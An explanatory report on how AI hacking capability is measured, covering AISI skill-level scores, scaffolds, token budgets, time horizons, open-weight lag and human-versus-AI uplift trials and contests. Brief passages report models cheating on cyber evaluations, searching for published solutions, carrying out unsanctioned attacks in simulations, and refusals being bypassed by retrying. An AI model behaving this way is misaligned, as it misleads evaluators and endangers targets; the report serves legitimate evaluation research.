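The newer version of Mythos Preview probably didn't cause the drop, because AISI found that it performed better than the first. Stricter scoring could have lowered the figure, but GPT-5.5's score rose from 66.7% to 71.4%. AISI may have run more attempts, or replaced or corrected one or two tasks. If both Mythos Preview figures come from 105 attempts, successes fell from 77 to 72. One task that the model went from always solving to never solving would account for that drop.

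The change is well within the margin of error, but it reverses the ranking. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by about six points in the earlier figures and trails it by about three in the later ones. AISI considered the two models too close to rank on these tasks.

### What else moves a score

AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model, and the model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI rewrote the instructions, improved the command-line tool and changed the agent's structure to help it with longer tasks. It developed these changes on a separate set of tasks, so the gain isn't just from tuning the scaffold to the test.

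The better scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens the old one needed. An attacker who built a similar scaffold could get the same results for roughly an eighth of the price.

A larger token budget raises scores too. AISI found that success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of points. An increase from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million is about 4.3 doublings. If each doubling added 4 points, a model that scored 50% at the lower budget would score about 67% at the higher one. Another 17 points would require a budget of a billion tokens. On the same scale, AISI's two weeks of work on the scaffold raised scores about as much as three doublings would.

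In its study with Irregular, AISI also gave the models a tool that condensed their earlier work, so they could continue when a conversation became too long to process at once. Without such a tool, a model may have to stop long before using 50 million tokens. The benefit of the larger budget therefore depends partly on the scaffold.

AISI tested several generations of models at a range of token budgets and found that newer models gain more from additional tokens than older ones. Applying the same low limit to every model therefore understates the rate of progress. Comparing an old model at 2.5 million tokens with a new one at 50 million overstates it, because part of the difference comes from the larger budget.

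Irregular has proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This may be more useful for judging whether an attack is affordable. Suppose 20 attempts at $1 each produce one success, so each success costs $20. At $4 per attempt, eight succeed and the cost per success falls to $10. At $12 per attempt, ten succeed, but the cost per success rises to $24 because much of the extra money goes to attempts that had already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success fell and then rose in this way on their difficult tasks.

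Models can also obtain a flag without using the skill the task is supposed to test. A July 2026 post listed in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. A program that checks only whether the flag is correct will count a cheat as a success, so someone has to read the transcripts.

### Full marks at the lower levels

The two lowest levels no longer distinguish the leading models from one another. According to The Decoder, every current frontier model has fully solved the basic tasks since at least February 2026. GPT-5.5 has a 99% success rate at the practitioner level.

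This result came only months after AISI reported a 50% success rate on apprentice-level tasks, but part of the increase comes from a larger token budget. AISI normally charts apprentice-level success at 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and it gave GPT-5.5 up to 50 million.

Once models solve every apprentice task on every attempt, their scores on those tasks can't show which model is most capable or how much a new one has improved, even if the difference is large. Evaluators call this saturation.

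AISI has responded partly by keeping the limit of 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold for its long-term trends, though it admits that both make current models look less capable than they are. Without the limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon. Even with the limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

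The expert tasks that GPT-5.5 failed were probably not the longest in the suite. If AISI used the same tasks in both analyses, each task it failed should take an expert less than eight hours, so the amount of work alone doesn't explain the failures.

UK AISI's list of posts, which runs to late October 2026, shows no new scores by skill level after July. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, a more recent OpenAI model, but its September post covers unsanctioned attacks the model carried out in simulations. The published scores therefore end well before the newest models.

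### One average for four levels

Evaluators sometimes combine the levels into one success rate, which hides where a model is strong. Two invented models attempt the 70 tasks that AISI uses for comparisons over time:

| Level | Tasks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | 18 | 95% | 90% |
| Apprentice | 25 | 80% | 65% |
| Practitioner | 19 | 40% | 50% |
| Expert | 8 | 10% | 44% |
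| All tasks | 70 | 65% | 65% |

For Model A, the expected number of successes is 18 × 0.95 + 25 × 0.80 + 19 × 0.40 + 8 × 0.10 = 45.5 out of 70, or 65%. Model B's total is just under 45.5, but it succeeds at expert tasks more than four times as often, which matters to anyone worried about serious attacks.

The averages match only because most of the tasks are easy. If each level counted equally, Model A would average 56% and Model B 62%. Neither weighting is inherently correct, since the number of tasks at each level reflects what AISI chose to write, and equal weights would let a level with eight tasks count as much as one with 25.

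Looking at the expert level separately also has a drawback, because it has only eight tasks and a single one can change the score substantially. If a model's successor solves one more of them every time and otherwise performs the same, its expert score rises by 12.5 percentage points, while its average over all 70 tasks rises by only 1.4. The rise in the expert score looks like a major advance, but it could mean either that the successor has become much better at hacking or that its training data included a description of one obscure technique.

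The average success rate can also rise while performance on some tasks falls. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. A company that relies on a model to find one kind of flaw in its software may therefore get worse results after upgrading to a model with a higher average score.

### How far open-weight models lag

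AISI has also used its success rates to measure how long open-weight models take to catch up. Anyone can download these models, run them privately and remove their safeguards. Defenders can use the lag to estimate roughly how long they have to prepare before a new capability becomes available without restrictions.

In July 2026, AISI compared models on the 70 tasks, with five attempts at each and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models that had come out four months before it. This held at all four skill levels. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. (On simulated networks, GLM-5.2's lag was longer, at just under seven months.)

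The matching results at all four levels are only limited evidence that GLM-5.2 is as capable as Opus 4.6. Leading models had fully solved the basic tasks by February 2026, so GLM-5.2 could hardly have done better than Opus 4.6 on them. The harder levels are more informative, but the expert level in this set has only eight tasks. AISI repeated the comparison with its full suite of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per attempt, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

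A lag measured in months also depends on which closed models are available for comparison. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) places DeepSeek V4-Pro between GPT-5, from August 2025, and Opus 4.5, from November 2025. If V4-Pro is nearer to GPT-5, its lag is closer to eight months than to five.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models' capabilities, because it didn't optimise its setup for them. Safeguards made little difference to the results. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mainly in reverse engineering, and AISI got past this by retrying a few times.

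The open-weight models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and actual costs may differ. At those prices, an attacker could buy about 45 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Comparing models at equal token counts leaves out this advantage.

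The four-month lag is the time open-weight models took to match the closed models of February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 arrived in April with some of the largest gains AISI had recorded, and AISI cautioned that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match those gains. To keep the lag at four months, an open-weight model would have had to match Mythos Preview by August.

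AISI planned to test the next candidate, Kimi K3, on the same basis once its developer released the weights. The joint British and American assessment in July used only a selection of tests, which CAISI attributed to how the model was hosted. In that assessment, Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models. By late October, AISI's list of posts included no result for Kimi K3 on the 70 tasks.

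## Measuring difficulty by the time experts need

Skill levels sort tasks into a few broad groups, and the top group has no upper limit. A task that takes an expert two hours and one that takes two weeks can both count as expert-level. Time is a finer scale, and evaluators can measure it by timing people as they work. METR, a research non-profit, developed a way to score AI models on this scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Thomas Kwa and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and applies it to programming tasks. AISI and several independent researchers have since applied it to hacking.

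### From task lengths to a time horizon

The first step is to give each task a length, which is the time a human expert takes to complete it. METR uses the geometric mean of the times of people who succeeded, which gives one slow worker less influence than the ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. Excluding people who failed can make a hard task look short. If three experts give up after a day and a fourth finishes in two hours, the task's length is recorded as two hours.

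The model then attempts every task, and the evaluator records each attempt as a success or a failure. The last step is to fit a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the task's length, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

The evaluator finds the values of h and k that make the model's results most likely. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half, whatever k is, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, k, describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by 2ᵏ.

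This is a logistic curve, like the one behind CAISI's ratings, but here difficulty is the logarithm of human time. The model's results determine only h and k.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. The chance of success is 80% when (t/h)ᵏ = 1/4, which gives t = h × (1/4)^(1/k). If a model's 50% horizon is 60 minutes, its 80% horizon is 15 minutes if k = 1 and about 6 minutes if k = 0.6.

| Task length | Chance of success if k = 1 | Chance of success if k = 0.6 |
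|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 91% | 80% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 70% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 30% |
| 8 hours | 11% | 22% |

The model with the flatter curve is less reliable on short tasks but succeeds twice as often on eight-hour ones, a difference that neither horizon alone would show.

Sean Peters, a software engineer who has measured hacking horizons, thinks the method's main advantage is that people understand the result. A policymaker can grasp that a model can "sustain a 6-minute offensive task half the time", as Peters (2025) put it in *Extending cyber task horizons*. The six minutes are the time a human expert needs for the task, though "sustain" may suggest that the model works for six minutes and then falters. The model's own working time isn't part of the formula and could be ten seconds or an hour.

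### AISI's doubling times

AISI calculates horizons from its narrow task suite, using a mix of measured and estimated expert times and its usual limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. It mostly reports the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

To measure progress, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, which means the horizon grows by a factor of about 2.8 a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or a factor of about 5.9 a year. A 16-minute horizon would take about 39 months to reach eight hours at the older rate and about 23 months at the newer one.

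That is a large revision for three months. AISI describes it as an acceleration, and newer models probably did improve faster. But the February figure covers only the period since late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AISI doesn't give the starting date of the November estimate. If that estimate started earlier, when progress was slower, some of the change comes from the choice of period.

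The February estimate doesn't depend heavily on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gives doubling times from 4.1 to 5.0 months, or growth of 7.6 to 5.3 times a year. This check can't detect an error that affects every model, such as wrong estimates of how long tasks take humans.

Such errors affect the trend less than the horizons themselves. If every task really takes experts half as long as AISI thinks, every horizon is twice what it should be, but the doubling time stays the same. A bias that grows with task length does distort the trend. Suppose the estimates are right for one-minute tasks but become steadily more inflated as tasks get longer, reaching 19 hours for a task that really takes ten. The logarithms of all the lengths are then about a tenth too large, and a measured doubling time of 4.7 months corresponds to a true one of about 5.2. So the estimates for long tasks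 could be off by nearly a factor of two and the doubling time would change by only about half a month.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then rose well above both trend lines. If Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was on the 4.7-month line, that trend would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours around August 2027. But by May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview was completing every task in the suite that takes an expert eight hours or more. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend. Two models released within weeks of each other are too little evidence to tell, especially since the test could barely measure them.

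### Why the method has reached its limit

Only six tasks in AISI's suite take experts eight hours or more, and none takes longer than 12. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved those six almost every time.

A horizon is easy to estimate when a model succeeds on most short tasks and fails on most long ones, because the data then show where the curve falls. When a model rarely fails, the evaluator has to guess how the curve continues beyond the longest task. Suppose a model succeeds 97% of the time on one-hour tasks and 95% of the time on eight-hour tasks. The curve through those two points has k ≈ 0.26 and gives an 80% horizon of about 3,500 hours. If the second figure is 94% instead, the horizon falls to about 400 hours. With only a handful of tasks, a single failed attempt changes the success rate by more than that one percentage point.

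To show this uncertainty, AISI resamples its tasks and runs at random 1,000 times, recalculates each model's horizon each time and plots the spread. For Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the upper ends of the error bars are very high. The spread doesn't include errors in the human times. Those times are least reliable for the six longest tasks, where they matter most, because AISI has only a few measured times for them.

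AISI can't calculate a horizon without a token limit, but the limit slightly changes what the horizon measures. A model that fails because it has used up 2.5 million tokens might have solved the task with 3 million, so for the strongest models the capped horizon partly measures how efficiently they use tokens.

Longer tasks would help, but timing them takes a lot of expert labour. Three experts attempting a 40-hour task would need 120 hours between them, and some might not finish. AISI also has two simulated networks, and it estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete one of them. It leaves both out of its time horizon estimates because two networks are too few to fit a curve.

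### First-solve times

Hacking competitions were already timing teams before AISI or anyone else timed experts to measure task difficulty. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) credits *Cybench* with proposing first-solve time, the time until the first team submits the flag, as an objective measure of difficulty. Cybench covers 40 problems in six categories, including cryptography and forensics.

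First-solve times are objective in that they don't rely on anyone's opinion, but they depend on how many teams took part. Suppose a typical team needs four hours for a problem, and about two-thirds of teams take between two and eight hours. The fastest of ten teams will typically finish in about 80 minutes, and the fastest of 100 in about 40 minutes. The same problem therefore looks half as hard in the larger competition.

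Other errors can make the recorded time too short or too long. Several members of a team may work on a problem together, so one recorded hour can represent five hours of labour. A team may also leave a problem until last, and then the recorded time includes all the time it spent on the others. The figures are therefore rough measures of one expert's working time, but they probably put the 40 problems in about the right order, since a problem that took 24 hours is almost certainly harder than one that took 11 minutes.

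Most of the *Cybench* benchmark is now too easy for AI models. Irregular reports that scores were 10% in early 2024, stayed mostly below 25% through late 2024, and reached 82% in November 2025. Peters also reports about 82% for Claude Opus 4.5, which had one attempt at each of the problems Anthropic selected.

### Sean Peters's hobby project

*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) was the first attempt to calculate time horizons for hacking across several years of models. Peters funded the work himself. He combined five sets of tasks so that task lengths would range from half a second to 25 hours.

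| Tasks | Number | Human time | Where the human times came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench, terminal commands for security work | 200 | 1 to 30 seconds | Peters did some by hand and estimated the rest |
| NL2Bash, general terminal commands | 162 | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | Estimates with AI help |
| InterCode-CTF, beginners' problems | 100 | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | Estimates with AI help |
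| NYU CTF, university competitions | 50 | 2 minutes to 6 hours | Estimates with AI help |
| *Cybench* | 40 | 2 minutes to 25 hours | First-solve times |

The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every five months since 2019. Peters listed the faults in his own study. Only the 40 *Cybench* problems had times from real competitors. He had hoped to collect more from competition websites, but most of the old pages were gone, and the datasets' creators didn't reply. He isn't a security professional, and as the tasks got longer he relied increasingly on a language model to estimate how long they would take.

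Each model attempted each task only once, so chance can easily put two models in the wrong order. A small model, o4-mini, scored slightly higher than the larger o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Peters thought chance was the most likely explanation. He also found that models searched the web for published solutions until he restricted their access.

He allowed 15 tool calls on the beginners' problems and 25 on the harder ones. Most of AISI's transcripts ran to at least 100 messages, so these limits must have stopped many attempts that were still making progress. They would have lowered scores most on long tasks, and more for strong models than for weak ones, because weak models tend to fail anyway.

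METR's horizon for programming at the time was about an hour, ten times longer than the one Peters found for hacking. Peters suggested that part of the gap comes from hacking itself. An exploit usually fails completely if one step is wrong, and the attacker learns little about why, whereas a programmer gets error messages and can debug. He also questioned his human completion times, because they were anchored to the fastest teams in elite competitions, while METR had timed ordinary professional developers. In a comment on the post, he agreed that this difference could explain a significant part of the gap.

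### The median competitor

Petrov and Volkov, whose competitions between AI and human teams were discussed earlier, had a much better source of human times. The company Hack The Box runs Cyber Apocalypse, a contest that drew 8,129 human teams in March 2025, and records how long the median participant takes from first opening a problem's files to submitting the flag. On this scale, Petrov and Volkov found a 50% horizon of about one hour. Peters's best models reached six minutes that same spring, when o3 came out.

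Some of the difference could arise because the clock keeps running while a participant sleeps or works on another problem, and the contest lasted several days. The choice of people could also contribute, but when Petrov and Volkov recalculated the horizon with only the top teams as the experts, for various definitions of "top", the estimate for this contest stayed within the same order of magnitude.

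The AI's setup probably matters as much. In Cyber Apocalypse, the best agent solved 20 of 62 problems and the next best solved 5. The winners had spent about 500 hours developing their scaffold, while the runner-up's software couldn't easily interact with remote machines, which about two-thirds of the problems required. A time horizon for a model with 500 hours of engineering behind it is hardly comparable to one for a model with 25 tool calls.

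### Lyptus Research and its ten professionals

In November 2025, Peters announced that he and Jack Payne were reviving the project. They wanted to run each model three to five times per task, pay a security expert to estimate task times, and add two benchmarks built on real software, CVE-Bench and CyberGym. Until then, all their data on longer tasks had come from competition problems.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, followed with a study in the spring of 2026. It used Peters's five sets of tasks and the two he had planned to add, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 452*. Ten offensive-security professionals set the human times. Lyptus Research's advertisement for the work, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered participants tasks matched to their skills. Matching avoids wasting specialists' time, but it shortens the measured times, because a cryptographer will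 finish a cryptography problem long before a web specialist will. A three-hour task in this study is therefore one that takes three hours for an expert in that kind of problem.

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the 50% horizon rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026, with 2 million tokens per attempt. The doubling time was 9.8 months over the whole period and 5.7 months since 2024.

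Lyptus then gave GPT-5.3-Codex 10 million tokens, five times the earlier budget, and its horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That 3.4-fold increase is nearly 1.8 doublings, which equals ten months of progress from new models at 5.7 months per doubling. A statement that a model "has a three-hour horizon" is therefore incomplete without the token limit.

Although professionals were involved, not every task was timed. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of how well models do without writing out their reasoning, reused the Lyptus times for CyBashBench. It had measured times for 36 of the 127 CyBashBench tasks it used (28%). AISI's share of timed tasks is slightly higher. CyBashBench tasks take people at most six minutes, so they are the quickest to time, and a smaller share of the long tasks may well have been timed.

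### Where the studies agree

The estimates differ in who supplied the human times, how much each model could do before the evaluator stopped it, and which success rate defines the horizon.

| Study | Source of human times | Limit per attempt | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 | Mostly estimates, some first-solve times | 15 or 25 tool calls | 6 minutes at 50% | About 5 months since 2019 |
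| Petrov and Volkov, March 2025 | Median contest participant | Chosen by each team | About 1 hour at 50% | – |
| Lyptus Research, early 2026 | Ten professionals | 2 million tokens | About 3 hours at 50% | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 |
| AISI, February 2026 | Experts, timed on over a third of tasks | 2.5 million tokens | 16 minutes at 80% (Sonnet 4.5) | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| METR, software | Timed professionals | – | About 1 hour at 50% in early 2025 | 4.2 months since late 2024, at 80% |

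AISI calculated the 4.2-month figure from METR's published data, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview. Including Mythos Preview lowers it to 4 months. METR's original estimate, which covered a longer period, was about seven months.

The horizons themselves don't reproduce well. If Peters's six minutes had doubled every five months, the best models would have reached about 18 minutes by February 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex came out. Lyptus measured 3.1 hours, about ten times as long. Both studies used some of the same benchmarks, so most of the difference must come from the human completion times, the limits on each attempt and the choice of tasks.

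AISI's and Lyptus's estimates, however, are closer than they look. If Sonnet 4.5 was on AISI's trend line, the best models of February 2026 should have had an 80% horizon of roughly half an hour. Lyptus's 50% horizon of 3.1 hours converts to an 80% horizon of 18 minutes if k = 0.6 and 46 minutes if k = 1, a range that includes half an hour. Both organisations used human times supplied by professionals and set similar token limits, which suggests that the method gives consistent results when evaluators agree on those two choices.

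Trends that go back to 2019 are not very reliable. Peters and Lyptus covered nearly the same years and the same early models, yet Peters's doubling time is about half of Lyptus's because they differ on the oldest models. Peters's five-month doubling time, which ends at a horizon of six minutes in June 2025, implies a horizon of about three hundredths of a second for GPT-2, shorter than any task in the set. Lyptus gave GPT-2 a horizon of 30 seconds. This thousandfold difference halves the doubling time, but it has no bearing on security, since GPT-2 could barely write a working command.

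For the period since 2024, the cyber estimates of doubling time are 4.7 and 5.7 months, and the software estimate is 4.2 months. These are close, and the models in all three studies largely overlap, so a general improvement in models would show up in each. The remaining differences still compound, so over two years a 5.7-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 18, and a 4.2-month one by about 52.

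AI 2027's *Security Forecast* uses a very different expert baseline from any of these studies. It defines a hacking horizon by the time a top professional team of five would need, and it lets the model submit up to ten answers as long as the model costs no more than the team. A one-hour horizon on that scale could represent five hours of work by someone more skilled than anyone most evaluators can hire.

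### Does a longer task mean a harder one?

The whole method assumes that models find tasks harder when people need longer for them. On average they do. Kwa and colleagues described their curve as a fairly good fit in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and Peters got respectable fits too, with a pseudo-R² between 0.25 and 0.40. (This statistic compares the curve with a prediction that gives every task the same chance of success, and its values run much lower than those of an ordinary R².)

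Part of the fit may come from how researchers assemble their tasks. In Peters's data, the tasks of a few seconds are single commands and the tasks of several hours are competition problems. A model that is good at commands and bad at competition problems would therefore succeed less often on longer tasks, even if length made no difference within either group. There is some sign of this in METR's data, where success rates jump at about one minute, exactly where one set of tasks ends and another begins.

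The shape of the curve has also led to a dispute about why models fail on long tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord noticed in 2025 that METR's results look like radioactive decay, as if a model had the same small chance of making a task-ending mistake in each minute of work, measured by the time a human would need. Under this model, the 50% horizon is a half-life. With a half-life of 60 minutes, the chance of completing a task of t minutes is 0.5^(t/60), which gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. Later analyses found that success falls more slowly on long tasks than this model predicts, and in 2026 Ord concluded that the risk of a task-ending mistake declines as a task goes on.

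*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that the curve can't show this, because it mixes changes in risk during a task with differences between tasks. Suppose the risk of failure is constant within every task, but half the tasks suit the model, giving it a half-life of ten hours, and the other half don't, giving it ten minutes. Its average success rate is 74% on ten-minute tasks, 47% on one-hour tasks and 25% on ten-hour tasks. The rate drops quickly and then levels off, as it would if the risk fell during each task, but here the cause is that nearly all the successes on longer tasks are on those that suit the model.

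This matters for extrapolating from a horizon to a longer attack. If models become steadier, they are not much more likely to fail a 20-hour attack than a 10-hour one. If tasks simply differ in how well they suit models, an attack that includes even one long stretch of unsuitable work will probably fail. The paper proposes running the same task many times to separate the two effects. Evaluators who already repeat their runs, as AISI does, have the kind of data this needs.

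A task that takes human experts a long time can suit a model well. AISI gave GPT-5.5 a reverse-engineering problem that would take an expert about 12 hours, as long as the longest task in the suite. GPT-5.5 solved it in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, about 70 times as fast, at a cost of $1.73.

The human time may be an estimate, since Digital Today, a Korean news site, wrote only that an expert "could spend" about 12 hours on the task. Even if an expert needed only three hours, the model would still have been 17 times as fast. Reverse engineering also seems likely to favour a language model. A person has to read many pages of machine instructions, keep notes on what each part does and write small programs to test a theory. A model reads and writes all of that in seconds, so a task that takes a person hours may involve little that is hard for the model.

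This task was picked because the contrast was so large, which makes it weak evidence about tasks in general. But the rest of AISI's results suggest the same thing. GPT-5.5 solved the six longest expert-level tasks every time once AISI removed the token limit, so its failures at that level were probably all on shorter tasks. A security team that knew only the model's time horizon would have expected it to fail on the 12-hour program and succeed on the shorter tasks.

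## People and AI tested on the same tasks

A task's skill label is an expert's opinion, and its length in hours is often an estimate, so neither shows whether real apprentices can solve it. The only way to find out is to have some of them try. Since 2024, several teams have given people and AI models the same hacking tasks. Most of these teams wanted to learn about the models, but their results also give some evidence about the labels.

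Such studies can support three claims that are easy to confuse: a model working alone may do as well as a person, it may help a novice do what used to require more experience, or it may help an expert work faster. Any of these can be true without the others. A chatbot that can't complete an attack by itself may still help a novice by explaining error messages, and an agent as good as an expert may save the expert no time if checking its work takes as long as doing the job.

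### Novices with chatbots

At AISI's request, the American research organisation RAND tested how much chatbots help people who aren't expert hackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 157 people that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Only half of them could use AI. Some participants were novices and others were technical users, a few with a background in cybersecurity.

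The participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of questions that together make up a complete attack. The chains covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. Participants had up to eight hours, and those in the AI group used chatbots running models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical users. The gains in completion were generally not statistically significant.

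An 18-point gain would matter a great deal, but the trial was probably too small to show whether it was real. If half the participants were novices, about 39 novices had AI and 39 didn't. If the completion rate was 40% without AI and 58% with it, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 22 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 40. RAND would have needed about 117 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an 18-point gain.

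Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and attribute it to some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to continue. If the chatbot mainly kept novices motivated, it would help a criminal with money at stake less, because that criminal may not need encouragement.

Among those who finished a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical users with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. These differences weren't significant either. If AI helped some slow novices finish who would otherwise have failed, their times lowered the AI group's average speed, and the real speed-up for novices was larger.

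Safeguards also reduced the gain. Half of the people with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages to get past the refusal. An attacker using an open-weight model without safeguards wouldn't lose time to refusals.

In the trial, people with technical training, including some with security experience, mostly couldn't complete the harder chains in a working day, so labelling those chains "technical non-expert" would be wrong. But the trial can't show which higher level on AISI's scale they belong to, because it had no group of practitioners or experts who might have solved them.

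### The same challenges with an agent

A few months later, RAND's researchers tried the challenges again without participants. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a model run commands itself, with Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only when programs stopped responding.

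Sperisen and colleagues concluded that people without security expertise can now solve all these challenges if they can install Claude Code. This is an inference, since no novice took part in the second test. It is reasonable because the researchers contributed so little, but they did know what a finished attack looked like and could tell whether a program had hung or was just slow. Giving the agent to twenty novices would be an inexpensive way to test the conclusion.

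In one result, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues point out that real attackers could do the same on a system whose owners haven't fully cleaned up after an earlier break-in. But a run that starts partway through isn't comparable to a person's attempt from the beginning as a measure of difficulty, and a report that a model solved a task is weaker evidence than a success rate.

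The two studies differ both in the models and in how people used them. A novice using a chatbot has to understand its advice, type it in and correct it when it fails, whereas an agent does the work itself. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from letting them act.

Once an agent can complete a task alone, the amount it helps a novice is roughly the difference between its success rate and the novice's. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, a novice who can start it will also succeed about 90% of the time. Someone who used to succeed 5% of the time gains 85 points, and an expert who already succeeded 85% of the time gains 5. The novice hasn't become more skilled, however, and may be stuck as soon as the agent is.

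### Earlier uplift trials

Meta had run a similar trial with a weaker model, described in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024). Participants had an hour to work through a four-phase attack, once with a language model and once without. Novices completed 39 phases in total with the model and 32 without it, a gain of 22%. Skilled attackers completed 6% fewer with it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished the attack.

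Learning can also cause differences between two stages. Someone who has just spent an hour attacking one system will probably do better on the next, whatever tools they have. This problem is larger in a longer study, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), which follows a novice learning to solve CTFs with AI help and compares the results with those of entrants in a national contest. A novice who practises for long enough will get closer to those entrants even without help.

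AI has produced clearer gains on a defensive task. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), people with little experience of network traffic data became significantly better at intrusion detection (spotting attacks in that data) when they worked with a language model. The model pointed out relevant features and explained them. This kind of help may matter less in a long attack, where the novice also has to carry out each step and one mistake can block everything after it.

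### AI teams in human competitions

Competitions have far more participants than trials do. Palisade Research, the non-profit where Petrov and Volkov work, organised AI tracks at two Hack The Box competitions in March 2025. In AI vs. Humans, teams had 48 hours for 20 challenges. Cyber Apocalypse lasted about five days and had 62 challenges. The best agent at both was CAI (Cybersecurity AI), which is unrelated to the American institute CAISI.

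| Event | CAI's rank | Registered teams | Teams that solved at least one challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | 20th | 403 (top 5.0%) | 158 (top 12.7%) |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 859th | 8,129 human teams (top 10.6%) | 3,994 (top 21.5%) |

Petrov and Volkov reported that the best AI outperformed 90% of humans in Cyber Apocalypse. More than half of those human teams solved nothing, and many of them may have registered without seriously trying. Ranking the AI among teams that solved at least one problem is therefore a better comparison, though it still includes people who stopped after one easy problem.

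The choice of challenges affected the ranks too. For AI vs. Humans, the organisers picked only cryptography and reverse-engineering problems that an agent could solve without contacting another machine, and set the difficulty so that one of their own agents would solve about half. But four of the seven agents in the event each solved 19 of the 20 problems. The broader mix of challenges in Cyber Apocalypse, held a week later, was much harder for the same agents.

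Ranks also change during an event. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a paper by CAI's developers, reports that CAI was 6th overall in AI vs. Humans after three hours, when they paused it. It finished 20th. Teams that solve the same number of challenges are ranked by speed, so the 14 teams that overtook CAI presumably solved the one challenge it had missed. An agent can rank high early because it is fast and still lack the skill to solve the hardest challenge.

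Some human teams worked about as fast as the AI teams. Their members told Petrov and Volkov that they had competed for years and recognised the standard techniques. Such people are unusual even among security professionals. A professional with ten years' experience who has never competed might take much longer on the same problems, but might be better at a company's security work.

Palisade later entered GPT-5 in contests for the world's best teams. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that it finished 25th in one of the year's hardest events, ahead of 93% of the humans. It placed between the teams ranked third and seventh in the world, which finished 24th and 26th. That is impressive, but the third-ranked team's 24th place also shows how much results vary between events, so a single 25th-place finish can't establish that GPT-5 is as good as that team.

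*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) tested 12 combinations of agent and model on the fresh challenges from a live event. The strongest scored 4,900 points in about a fifth of the total running time. That score would have put it second among the top ten human teams. The best result of 12 overstates what a user would get by picking one combination in advance, although agents with both long-term planning and good interactive tools consistently did best.

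Some challenges that people found hard were easy for agents, and vice versa. Agents did worse on some challenges that needed a lot of interaction with the target, which people managed comparatively well. An agent that ranks second overall may therefore have solved a quite different set of challenges from the human team just below it.

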